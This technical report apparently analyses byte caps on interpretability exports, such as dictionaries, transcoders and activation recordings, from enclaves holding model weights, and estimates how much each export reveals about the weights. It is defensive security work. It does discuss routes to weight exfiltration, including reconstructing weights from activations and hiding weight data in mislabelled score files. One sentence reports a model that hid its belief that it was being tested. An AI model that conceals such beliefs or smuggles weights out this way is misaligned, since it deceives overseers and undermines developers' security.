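A dictionary of 262,144 features for one layer of Gemma 3 27B contains 2 × 5,376 × 262,144 = 2.8 billion numbers, or 5.6 GB at two bytes each. Only a few dozen features may be active for a given token, but the file has to include all 262,144 because different tokens activate different features.

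| Features per layer | Layers | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | one | 0.35 GB | 1.07 GB | 0.47 GB |
| 262,144 | one | 5.6 GB | 17.2 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 1,048,576 | one | 22.5 GB | 68.7 GB | 30.1 GB |
| 262,144 | all | 350 GB | 2.16 TB | 458 GB |

A full set of dictionaries is as large as the model when

number of features per layer = model size / (4 × width × layers)

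where the 4 comes from two matrices at two bytes per number. This happens at about 40,000 features per layer for Gemma 3 27B, 98,000 for Llama 3.1 405B and 570,000 for Kimi K2. Kimi K2's figure is so much higher because its experts add to its size but not to its width.

### Transcoders and networks that span layers

A transcoder has the same two matrices as a sparse autoencoder, so it is the same size when it has the same number of features. But it is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP block from the block's input, so its features describe what the block does. Google DeepMind also trained versions with a skip connection, an extra width × width matrix that maps the input directly to the output and handles the linear part of the computation. Such a matrix adds 58 MB per layer on Gemma 3 27B and 537 MB per layer on Llama 3.1 405B, where it is half the size of a transcoder with 16,384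 features.

A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on several layers together, so that one feature can represent a concept that the model spreads over those layers. In the version that Google DeepMind used, each feature reads from one layer and helps rebuild that layer and any later ones in the set. With four layers, a feature that reads from the first has four decoder columns, and one that reads from the last has only one. If the features are evenly divided among the layers, each has an average of 2.5 decoder columns and one encoder row:

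numbers in the crosscoder = 3.5 × width × number of features

With a million features on Gemma 3 27B, that is 39.5 GB. Four separate autoencoders with a million features in total would take up 22.5 GB.

A cross-layer transcoder does the same for transcoders, usually across every layer of the model. Features at the first of L layers need L sets of decoder columns, features at the second need L − 1, and so on down to one set at the last layer. These add up to L × (L + 1) / 2 sets, and the encoders add L more. With F features per layer, the total is

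numbers = width × F × L × (L + 3) / 2

For a fixed number of features per layer, the size of a cross-layer transcoder therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A set of ordinary transcoders has 2 × width × F × L numbers, so the cross-layer version is (L + 3) / 4 times as large. The table compares the two at 16,384 features per layer, without skip connections.

| Model | Layers | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
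|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21.8 GB | 355 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 135 GB | 4.4 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 28.7 GB | 458 GB |

Researchers accept the extra size of cross-layer transcoders because the attribution graphs drawn with them are easier to read. These graphs trace how features in earlier layers influence later features and the model's answer. Similar features often appear in many layers, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, every copy becomes another point on the graph. When Google DeepMind compared the two types on a Gemma 3 1B model, the cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the answer.

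The cross-layer transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The formula gives

2,048 × 65,536 × 16 × 19 / 2 = 20.4 billion numbers

At two bytes each, the parameters take up 41 GB, about 16 times the size of the model's weights. The team trained the network in 17 hours on one machine with eight processors, but lists the number of parameters as one reason these networks remain expensive to train and analyse.

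### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of five Gemma 3 sizes. Every layer of each model has autoencoders for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block and the residual stream after that block, as well as transcoders with and without skip connections.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes four autoencoders for each site and layer, with 16,384 or 262,144 features and two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider selection, including residual-stream autoencoders with a million features. The team trained crosscoders on the same four layers, and cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes. It had to split the transcoders' decoder weights across many devices.

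The table below gives the total size of the four residual-stream autoencoders on every layer of one version of each model, calculated from the models' dimensions.

| Model | Layers | Width | Numbers in the autoencoders | Multiple of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 640 | 12.8 billion | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 33.4 billion | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 97 billion | 24 |
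| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 205 billion | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 371 billion | 14 |
| Total | | | 720 billion | 16 |

The five models have about 44 billion parameters in total. The residual-stream autoencoders for their base and chat versions have 1.44 trillion. The autoencoders for MLP outputs have the same number, and the two kinds of transcoder together have twice as many. If the team trained everything in the report's list, the release has at least 5.8 trillion parameters, or 11.5 TB at two bytes each, before counting the attention autoencoders, the crosscoders and the wider selection for the four chosen layers.

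The multiple falls from 48 to 14 as the models grow because every model has the same number of features per layer. With that number fixed, a dictionary's size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the weights in a layer of a dense model grow roughly with the square of the width. If researchers increased the number of features in proportion to the width, the multiple would stay about the same. *Qwen-Scope* does this for its dense models, giving each dictionary 16 times as many features as the model's width.

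### Files released for larger models

Published dictionaries for the largest open models cover only one layer. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is a 4.3 GB file for layer 50 of a 70-billion-parameter model. It stores each number in four bytes, which implies about 1.07 billion numbers and matches 65,536 features at the model's width of 8,192. Converting the file to two bytes per number would halve the export to 2.15 GB.

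Goodfire also trained two autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents them as the first for that model. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, according to *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* give the mathematical one a width of 7,168 and four times as many features, or 28,672. Its 411 million numbers take up 0.82 GB at two bytes each, about 0.1% of the model's size at one byte per parameter.

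Goodfire also trained an autoencoder on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the largest of these models. Its post doesn't give the number of features, but the model has the same width as DeepSeek R1, so a dictionary with as many features as R1's would also take up 0.82 GB.

Google's transcoders for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B provide another check on the formula. The model's width is 2,304, so a transcoder with 16,384 features has 75.5 million numbers and takes up 302 MB at four bytes each. In *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, the folder for one layer takes up 1.51 GB, the size of five such transcoders. It probably holds one for each of five sparsity levels.

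| Release | Layers covered | Features per layer | Size | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 65,536 (inferred) | 4.3 GB | measured |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1 (mathematics) | 1 | 28,672 | 0.82 GB | calculated |
| Google, Gemma 2 2B transcoders | 1 | 16,384 | 1.51 GB for the folder | measured |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 81,920 | 107 GB | calculated |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 131,072 | 43 GB | calculated |
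| Draye and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 16, cross-layer | 65,536 | 41 GB | calculated |

The calculated sizes assume two bytes per number and count one dictionary per layer. *Qwen-Scope* provides two per layer for Qwen3.5-27B, one with 50 active features and one with 100, so the full set takes up 215 GB. With one dictionary per layer, the dictionaries together have 54 billion numbers, twice as many as the model. The widest dictionaries for the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B together have 21 billion numbers, about 60% as many as the model, though they have more features per layer.

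### One layer or all of them?

Most users of a large release need only a small part of it. Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream autoencoders from the four selected layers for finding features connected with a behaviour or steering the model with them. For most people, it suggests autoencoders with 262,144 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. One such autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B takes up 5.6 GB, and one for each of the four layers takes up 22.5 GB in total. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* also recommends 65,536 features as an alternative, which would cut these sizes to a quarter.

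Attribution graphs require transcoders on every layer. Google DeepMind recommends those with skip connections and says users may prefer 16,384 features, because using more takes a great deal of computation. At that size, a full set takes up 25 GB for Gemma 3 27B, 203 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and 35 GB for Kimi K2. With 262,144 features, the Gemma set would be 353 GB.

Users who already know which features they want need far less data. Each feature consists of one encoder row and one decoder column, which together take up 66 KB on Llama 3.1 405B, so a hundred features take up 6.6 MB.

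### Descriptions and examples

Researchers can't tell what a dictionary's features mean from its weights alone. To find out, they look at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly, then write a short description or have a language model write one. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, provides access to features, explanations and activations for public models, with complete data exports for some autoencoders (*API and Exports*).

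Descriptions of 262,144 features, at 100 bytes each, add only 26 MB. Examples take up more space because each feature needs several passages of text, usually with a number showing how strongly each token activated the feature. Twenty passages of 100 tokens, at four bytes of text and a two-byte activation value per token, would take up 12 KB per feature.

Published files suggest this estimate is about right. The *gemma-scope-transcoders* repository, from the Hugging Face user mntss, includes a folder of feature data for 26 layers. The files range from 128 to 169 MB per layer and total 3.98 GB. The folder's name suggests they contain examples for each feature. If each layer has 16,384 features, as in Google's transcoders, the data take up about 9.3 KB per feature.

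That is as much as the transcoders, which take up 151 MB per layer at two bytes per number. Wider models need more space for each feature's weights, but not for its examples. For 262,144 features, examples at 9.3 KB each would add about 2.4 GB, increasing the size of the export by 43% for Gemma 3 27B but only 14% for Llama 3.1 405B. If the passages come from a public dataset, researchers could save most of this space by exporting only their locations and looking up the text outside.

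Examples are especially important when users can't run the model. Goodfire published databases of the strongest examples for its DeepSeek R1 features because most independent researchers would find the model difficult to run. Outsiders can't run a private model at all. They could still read the examples and compare the features' vectors, but to see which features are active in a new text, they would need the model's activations for that text. Researchers who export a dictionary therefore still need either recorded activations or continued access to the enclave.

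### Will researchers need larger dictionaries?

Some evidence suggests that wider dictionaries find more features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes that a model's representations consist of basic features and that a dictionary recovers the most common ones first. Larger dictionaries should then keep those features and add rarer ones. In tests on autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, many features in the small autoencoders also appeared in all the larger ones. If the theory holds for private models, someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a specific kind of deception, has good reason to want a wide dictionary. However, the tests used two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, and not models that write text.

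Other methods could make dictionaries less important. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that researchers can interpret a model's neurons, the units inside its MLP blocks, without training a dictionary. They found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 neurons in each of its 126 layers, or 6.7 million in total. Descriptions of 100 bytes each would take up 0.67 GB, and examples at 9.3 KB per neuron would add about 62 GB.

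Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with written text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, so the pair is about twice its size, or 1.6 TB for Llama 3.1 405B. Reading the descriptions requires only the first model, but that is still a modified copy of the original. Anthropic released trained versions for open models. It also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

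Two of the main research groups have also changed their priorities. Google DeepMind says it has given less priority to fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, though it still expects Gemma Scope 2 to be useful. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations directly. A monitor can be as small as a linear probe, so this research could produce much smaller exports than a set of dictionaries for every layer.

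## Does the number of bytes measure what an export reveals about the weights?

An egress cap limits how many bytes leave the system, but the developer wants to limit what those bytes reveal about the weights. A file of n bytes can carry at most n bytes of information about the weights, whatever its format. Many files carry far less, and two exports of equal size can reveal very different amounts.

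### Why a file can't reveal more than its size

A file of n bits has 2^n possible contents, so it can distinguish at most 2^n possible versions of the weights. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, set out how to measure leakage from a program that takes a secret input and a known input and produces a visible output. If the secret is the weights W, the known input is the researcher's text X and the output is the exported file Y, the information revealed is

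I = H(W | X) − H(W | X, Y)

Here H is the uncertainty about the weights, in bits, for someone who knows whatever stands after the bar. If the program always produces the same output from the same inputs, then

I ≤ the smaller of (size of the file, size of the weights)

Yasuoka and Terauchi use the example of a two-bit password with four equally likely values. A program that prints the password reveals two bits. A login program that only reports whether one particular guess was right outputs one bit, which reveals 0.81 bits on average.

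A limit on bytes appeals to developers because nobody has to judge what a file contains. An export of 8.1 GB from Llama 3.1 405B can't hold more than 1% of the 810 GB of stored weights, even if a compromised program disguised pieces of the weights as test scores. This bound holds only if the operator counts everything a recipient can observe, including the timing of messages, which Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's post on upload limits could also encode bits. A byte limit also doesn't measure how valuable the exported information is, so a useful training technique that fits in a few kilobytes can pass it.

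### The weights hold less information than their file size suggests

An export capped at 1% of the weights' stored size can contain more than 1% of their information, because the usual 16-bit format uses more bits than the weights need. Each number has one bit for its sign, seven for its digits and eight for its exponent, which sets the scale. Most weights are of similar scale, so a few exponents account for nearly all of them. In three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, *ZipServ* (2026) found that the exponent carries only about 2.6 to 2.7 bits of information. Each weight therefore needs about 10.6 bits, and the file can shrink by a factor of 1.5 without any loss. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would take 536 GB.

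A thief might also accept a less exact copy. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up about 203 GB, so a cap of 10% of its 16-bit size, or 81 GB, would let the thief take 40% of a usable copy.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits of training data per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits each, 405 billion parameters would hold 182 GB of memorised data, but reproducing everything the model does could take more.

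Activations have the same redundancy as weights. In one 8-billion-parameter model, *LCT* (2026) measured 2.6 to 2.7 bits of information per exponent for the weights and 0.6 to 3.9 bits for different groups of activations. Compression therefore shrinks both files by broadly similar amounts, so it can't explain why a recording of activations many times larger than the model reveals no more than the model contains.

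### Large recordings repeat themselves

The model computes its activations from the text and the weights, so if the recipient already has the text, anything new in a recording of the activations comes from the weights. A recording of a billion tokens at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 32.8 TB, about 40 times the size of the model, but it can't reveal more than 810 GB about the weights, because that is their total size.

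The ceiling is much lower for an early layer, because activations depend only on the parts of the model that the text has already passed through. Llama's token table takes up 4.2 GB and each layer about 6.4 GB, so activations recorded after the first layer can reveal at most 10.6 GB of information about the weights. A 32.8 TB recording made there is over 3,000 times larger than that. The ceiling is about 405 GB halfway through the model.

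In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, how much a recording reveals about the weights also depends on the text, because each token uses only a few of the experts. A recording made on a narrow subject may reveal almost nothing about experts that none of its tokens use.

None of this justifies giving researchers a larger allowance for activations. A recording's size is certain to overstate what it reveals about the weights only if the recording is larger than the weights that produced it. In a smaller recording, every number could in principle be new information. A larger recording may already determine much of the model.

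### A counting argument for one linear layer

The simplest case is a single matrix that turns d input numbers into m output numbers. The matrix has d × m unknown entries, and each recorded pair of input and output gives m equations, one for each output number. If d pairs have independent inputs, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others, they give d × m equations and determine the whole matrix.

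Those pairs contain

d × m output numbers + d × d input numbers

The outputs alone are as large as the matrix if both use the same number of bytes per number. For an attention matrix in Llama 3.1 405B, d and m are both 16,384, so the matrix and the outputs that determine it each take up 537 MB. The inputs add another 537 MB if the recipient doesn't already have them. A billion-token recording would contain about 61,000 times as many input-output pairs as needed, and the extra pairs would only help average out rounding errors.

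A complete layer isn't linear, but counting equations and unknowns still sets a minimum. Each Llama layer has about 3.19 billion weights, and each token adds 16,384 numbers to a recording of the layer's output, so the recording needs at least 195,000 tokens to have as many numbers as there are unknown weights. Having enough equations doesn't mean that anyone can solve them, and finding a large language model's weights this way may be very hard.

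Counting bytes also works better than counting queries. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, considered a small network with d inputs and h internal units, which has d × h + h parameters. An ordinary answer from the network reveals one number, while a gradient with respect to the input reveals about d numbers, so an outsider needs about d times fewer gradients than answers to learn the network. With 1,000 inputs and 500 units, the network has 500,500 parameters, and learning them takes about 500 gradients or 500,000 answers. Both amount to about half a million numbers, so they count about equally toward a byte limit, but the answers use about 1,000 times as much of a query limit.

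### What a gigabyte reveals in different forms

The table compares exports of about 1 GB from Llama 3.1 405B, assuming each file is labelled accurately. The last column is a judgement based on the arguments below.

| Export | Contents of 1 GB | Most it could reveal about the weights | Caution per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10 million pass/fail results | 1.25 MB | very low |
| Text | 250 million tokens | about 31 MB at 1 bit per token | low for the weights, higher for imitation |
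| Sparse autoencoder | about 15,000 features | 1 GB, probably much less | moderate |
| Activations, one layer | about 30,500 tokens | 1 GB | high |
| Transcoder | about 15,000 features | 1 GB, probably less | highest |

**Scores** take up about 100 bytes per row, but a pass or fail is only one bit, and the recipient already knows the rest of the row. Stored as single bits, 8,000 results fit in a kilobyte. A few scores can still reveal a sensitive fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a closed model's parameter count from its answers to factual questions, drawing on evidence that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter.

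**Text** is mostly predictable. If it compresses to 1 bit per token, a level within reach in Redwood Research's compression experiment, the 250 million tokens would give at most 31 MB of information to a recipient who already had the small imitating model. Distillation is the greater concern with text. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets that an SL5 developer must protect, because an adversary could use them to "distill or reverse engineer" a model.

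Activations contain much more data per token, and the counting argument suggests that nearly every byte could reveal something about the weights until the recording is as large as the weights that produced it. But the recipient has activations only for the texts in the file and can't use them to run the model on new text.

**A sparse autoencoder** describes directions in activation space. Someone who has one can use it to analyse activations but not to produce them. Processing data can't add information about its source, so an autoencoder trained on recorded activations reveals no more about the weights than the recording does. It probably reveals much less per byte, since many of its features depend on the random numbers its training started from.

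**A transcoder** deserves the most caution because it does part of the model's work, including for text that nobody recorded.

### How much of the model is in a transcoder?

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that some transcoder features closely resemble individual neurons in the original MLP block. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and counted 0.7 or above as a match. The table shows their results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with sizes calculated at two bytes per number. The original MLP block is 157 MB.

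| Features | Transcoder size | Multiple of the block's size | Neurons with a match | Neuron-like features per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.34 GB | 2 | 78% | 24,000 |
| 262,144 | 2.7 GB | 17 | 93% | 5,300 |
| 1,048,576 | 10.7 GB | 68 | about 93% | 1,100 |

The largest transcoder is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only 1.4 times as many neuron-like features. A wide transcoder therefore reveals less per byte than a narrow one. Even the narrowest in the table is twice the size of the block it approximates, so a thief who could take either would take the weights.

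The copies are also imperfect, since a similarity of 0.7 is far from identical. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in their input, the alignment was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of that alignment came from the neuron-like features. They found a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, but didn't study those trained on the residual stream.

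Transcoders can nevertheless predict a model's answers well. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model with its MLP blocks replaced by transcoders. Its most likely next token matched the original model's 98.7% of the time. Such a replacement still depends on the original model for everything outside those blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a replacement built to analyse one prompt also reuses the original's attention patterns and adds corrections for the transcoders' errors. The MLP blocks contain about 81% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, so someone with a full set of transcoders for it would have approximations of most of the model but would lack the rest.

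Some interpretability exports are parts of the weights. If researchers study neurons directly, as Tigges and colleagues propose, exporting one neuron's vectors from Llama 3.1 405B means exporting 98 KB of its weights. Exporting a natural language autoencoder reveals more, because it consists of modified copies of the whole model. For files like these, the byte count only slightly overstates how much the export reveals about the weights.

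### Should each kind of export have its own budget?

Separate budgets would let a developer be generous with scores, which reveal about a thousandth of their size, and strict with transcoders, but somebody would have to establish what each file is. A program under an attacker's control could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of a table of scores. The developer would then have to trust the file's label, the code that made it or the person who checked it, and a byte cap was meant to avoid the need for that trust.

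Medical research has long faced this problem. Researchers work with patients' records inside secure environments, where staff check every output before it leaves. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, explain that human checkers can read tables and graphs but not trained models. Their survey of 20 such environments found a reliance on manual checking that is "likely not fit for purpose". *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software to help with these checks, partly because other scientists can't reproduce a result if the model behind it can't leave the environment.

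Software checks have limits too. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a formal guarantee, which holds for any recipient, from a test that tries to extract the secret. If the test fails to extract it, the file may be safe or the test may have been too weak. The paper therefore recommends that test developers validate their tests on cases where the answer is known. A developer could do the same for weight exports by hiding known amounts of weight data in ordinary-looking files and measuring how often its reviewers find the data. An exact general check is probably out of reach, because Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that deciding whether a program leaks more than a given amount is computationally very hard, even for simple programs without loops.

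The byte bound is a formal guarantee as Brännvall and colleagues define the term, so it makes sense to keep it as the outer limit and use judgements about content only to tighten it. With a total limit of 8.1 GB for Llama 3.1 405B, a developer might allow at most 1 GB for transcoders. If a researcher mislabels a transcoder as a set of scores, the export still can't exceed 8.1 GB. But if the developer allows 8.1 GB for each of the five kinds of export in the comparison, an attacker who can forge labels could export 40.5 GB of weights.

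## Which exports fit under a cap set relative to model size, and which do not?

Probes and papers fit under all three illustrative caps (0.1%, 1% and 10% of model size), even for the smallest reference model. Recordings long enough to train a dictionary exceed all three, even for the largest model. The table below gives each export's size as a percentage of model size, followed in brackets by the lowest cap that would allow it.

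| Export | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.00002% (0.1%) | 0.000004% (0.1%) | 0.000001% (0.1%) |
| One paper | 0.007% (0.1%) | 0.0005% (0.1%) | 0.0004% (0.1%) |
| 5,000 activations, to train a probe | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0.02% (0.1%) | 0.007% (0.1%) |
| 1,000 transcripts | 7.4% (10%) | 0.49% (1%) | 0.4% (1%) |
| One dictionary, 16,384 features | 0.65% (1%) | 0.13% (1%) | 0.05% (0.1%) |
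| One dictionary, 262,144 features | 10.4% (none) | 2.1% (10%) | 0.75% (1%) |
| Full output probabilities, 1 million tokens | 970% (none) | 32% (none) | 32% (none) |
| 40 million activations, one layer | 796% (none) | 162% (none) | 57% (none) |
| Dictionaries for all layers, 16,384 features each | 40% (none) | 17% (none) | 2.9% (10%) |
| Dictionaries for all layers, 262,144 features each | 647% (none) | 267% (none) | 46% (none) |

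All of these percentages are calculated from assumed sizes: 4 MB for a paper, 4 MB for the transcript of a million-token agent run, and two bytes for each number in the other exports.

If the logging software saves the whole conversation again at every step, the 1,000 transcripts take up 202 GB. That is 25% of the size of Llama 3.1 405B and almost four times the size of Gemma 3 27B, so the log would exceed every cap.

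Koriagin and colleagues found that 40 million activations were enough for a dictionary of 32,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, but the larger reference models probably need more. That dictionary has eight features for each number in one of the model's activations, and the same ratio on Llama 3.1 405B would mean about 131,000 features. In the longest training runs, dictionaries of roughly that size needed at least 160 million activations, which would take up 5.2 TB on Llama 3.1 405B, or 6.5 times the size of its weights. The experiments covered no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how many activations a much larger model would need.

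All of a project's exports also count toward the same cap. Under a 1% cap on Llama 3.1 405B, a team that takes out a paper and 1,000 transcripts has about 4.1 GB left, which is enough for one dictionary of 62,000 features.

### When does a recording become as large as the model?

For a dense model, a simple rule gives the number of tokens at which a recording of every layer matches the weights. In a standard design, each layer has four attention matrices of width × width, and an MLP block with two matrices of width × (4 × width). Together they contain 4 + 8 = 12 times width² parameters. At two bytes per number,

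model size ≈ 12 × layers × width² × 2

recording per token = layers × width × 2

tokens to match model size ≈ 12 × width

The number of layers cancels out because each extra layer adds weights and activations in the same proportion.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 12 × 16,384 = 196,608 tokens. The actual figure, 810 GB divided by 4.13 MB, is about 196,200. The close match is partly a coincidence, because Llama's layers don't follow the standard design. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its 128 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, which reduces the attention matrices from 4 to about 2.1 times width². Its MLP blocks are larger than standard, at 9.75 times width². The tables that convert between tokens and numbers add enough parameters to close nearly all of the small remaining gap.

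The rule is less accurate for Gemma 3 27B, giving 64,500 tokens when the actual figure is about 81,000. The gap comes from the sizes of the model's matrices, which *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists. Each MLP block has three matrices of 5,376 by 21,504, which together hold 12 × width² parameters, and attention adds another 2.3 × width². Over 62 layers this makes 25.6 billion parameters, matching the count in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* for the model without its token table and image encoder. The unusually large token table raises the multiplier to about 15.1, which gives 15.1 × 5,376, or about 81,000 tokens.

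Two dense models of the same size can have different break-even points. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which measured models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, found that performance varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes when the number of parameters outside the token tables stayed the same. A developer could therefore halve a model's width and quadruple its layers without much change in its size or, probably, its performance. Under the same cap, researchers could then export activations from every layer for half as many tokens, or from one layer for twice as many.

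### Why mixture-of-experts models leave more room

Adding experts increases a model's size but not the size of its activations. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for models with E experts per layer, in which each token uses one expert:

total parameters = token tables + (4 + 9 × E) × layers × width²

The active parameters come to 13 × layers × width² plus the token tables, regardless of the number of experts, E. If we leave out the token tables and store each weight and each activation in the same number of bytes, a recording of every layer's activations is as large as the model after (4 + 9 × E) × width tokens. That is 13 × width tokens with one expert, which is close to the dense rule, and 76 × width tokens with eight.

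Kimi K2 has smaller experts but many more of them. Each has about 0.86 times width² parameters, so the 385 in a layer add up to about 330 times width². The weights take up one byte each and the activations two, which halves the break-even point:

330 × 7,168 × 1/2 ≈ 1.18 million tokens

At 0.87 MB per token, an export reaches the rounded model size of 1 TB at 1.14 million tokens. For a dense model of the same width with two-byte weights, the export would match the model's size at about 86,000 tokens. Greenblatt likewise expected, in his proposal for Redwood Research, that mixture-of-experts models would suit upload limits because they might have more parameters relative to the text they produce.

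Later Kimi models have similar break-even points. *Kimi K2.6* has the same number of layers, width and experts as Kimi K2. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its 4-bit weights take up about 1.4 TB, and its 93 layers produce 1.33 MB of activations per token, so a full recording of activations is as large as the weights after 1.05 million tokens. This is slightly fewer tokens than for Kimi K2, even though K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take 4.2 million tokens.

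### What a 1% cap allows

A cap of 1% allows a hundredth of the break-even number of tokens. The table shows how many tokens a researcher could export in each form if they used the entire cap for that form.

| Form of export | Gemma 3 27B (540 MB) | Llama 3.1 405B (8.1 GB) | Kimi K2 (10 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 135 million | 2.0 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Activations at one layer | 50,000 | 247,000 | 698,000 |
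| Full output probabilities | 1,030 | 31,600 | 31,300 |
| Activations at all layers | 810 | 1,960 | 11,400 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the budget of 247,000 activations covers only three or four pages of text if the researcher records every layer, but that may be enough if they choose the text carefully. They could record the last token of 1,960 statements at all 126 layers, or of 5,000 statements at 49 layers. Either is plenty for finding out which layers represent whether a statement is true. The budget is also enough to follow a few short prompts through the whole model.

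Neither a 1% cap nor a 10% cap allows enough activations to be exported to train a dictionary outside the enclave. For Llama, 40 million activations would be 160 times the 1% cap, and a 10% cap allows only 2.5 million. Kimi K2 comes closest, with 7.0 million activations under a 10% cap, but the smallest set that Koriagin and colleagues found sufficient was 8 million, for a dictionary of 16,000 features and their shortest training runs.

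### Dictionaries for every layer

Taking out trained dictionaries avoids exporting the activations, but for a dense model a full set takes up the same share of the weights however large the model is. Suppose each dictionary has e features for every number in an activation, so that its number of features is e × width. It then contains 2 × e × width² numbers. With one dictionary per layer, the set's share of the model is

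(2 × e × layers × width²) / (12 × layers × width²) = e / 6

Both the width and the number of layers cancel out. To fit under a 10% cap, e would have to be 0.6 or less, so each dictionary would have fewer features than the activation has numbers. Researchers normally want many more features than that, because they expect a model to represent far more concepts than its activations have numbers. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B has eight features per number, and those in *Qwen-Scope* for dense models have 16. A full set of dictionaries at either ratio would exceed all three caps for any dense model.

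For Llama 3.1 405B, 262,144 features per layer means e = 16, so the formula gives 267%, the same as in the first table. The formula overestimates the share for models with more parameters per layer than the standard design. For example, the actual share for Qwen3.5-27B, also with e = 16, is about 200%.

Cross-layer transcoders get larger relative to the model as the model gets deeper. For a dense model, the ratio of their size to the model's is e × (layers + 3) / 24, where e is the number of features at each layer per number in the activation vector. For Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to over 500% even when e is 1.

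The larger the model, the smaller a single-layer dictionary is relative to it. The dictionary's size as a fraction of a dense model's is e / (6 × layers), which falls as the number of layers grows. It falls faster still if the number of features stays fixed while the width grows. A dictionary of 262,144 features is 124% of the size of Gemma 3 270M, 60% of the 1B model, 34% of the 4B, 17% of the 12B and 10.4% of the 27B. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure is 2.1%.

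Dictionaries for a few well-chosen layers, such as the four that Google DeepMind selected in each Gemma 3 model, may therefore fit under a cap that a full set would exceed. Four dictionaries of 262,144 features each are 8.5% of the size of Llama 3.1 405B and 3.0% of the size of Kimi K2, so either set would fit under a 10% cap. Four for Gemma 3 27B would not fit, because they are 42% of that model's size.

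A 10% cap also leaves room for a moderately sized dictionary at each of Kimi K2's 61 layers. Each dictionary could have about 57,000 features, or eight for each number in the activation, the same ratio as in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Percentage caps are tightest for small models

Papers and transcripts don't get smaller when the model does, so a cap set relative to model size allows fewer of them for small models. If each run produces a 4 MB transcript, a 0.1% cap has room for 13 runs of Gemma 3 27B, 202 of Llama 3.1 405B and 250 of Kimi K2.

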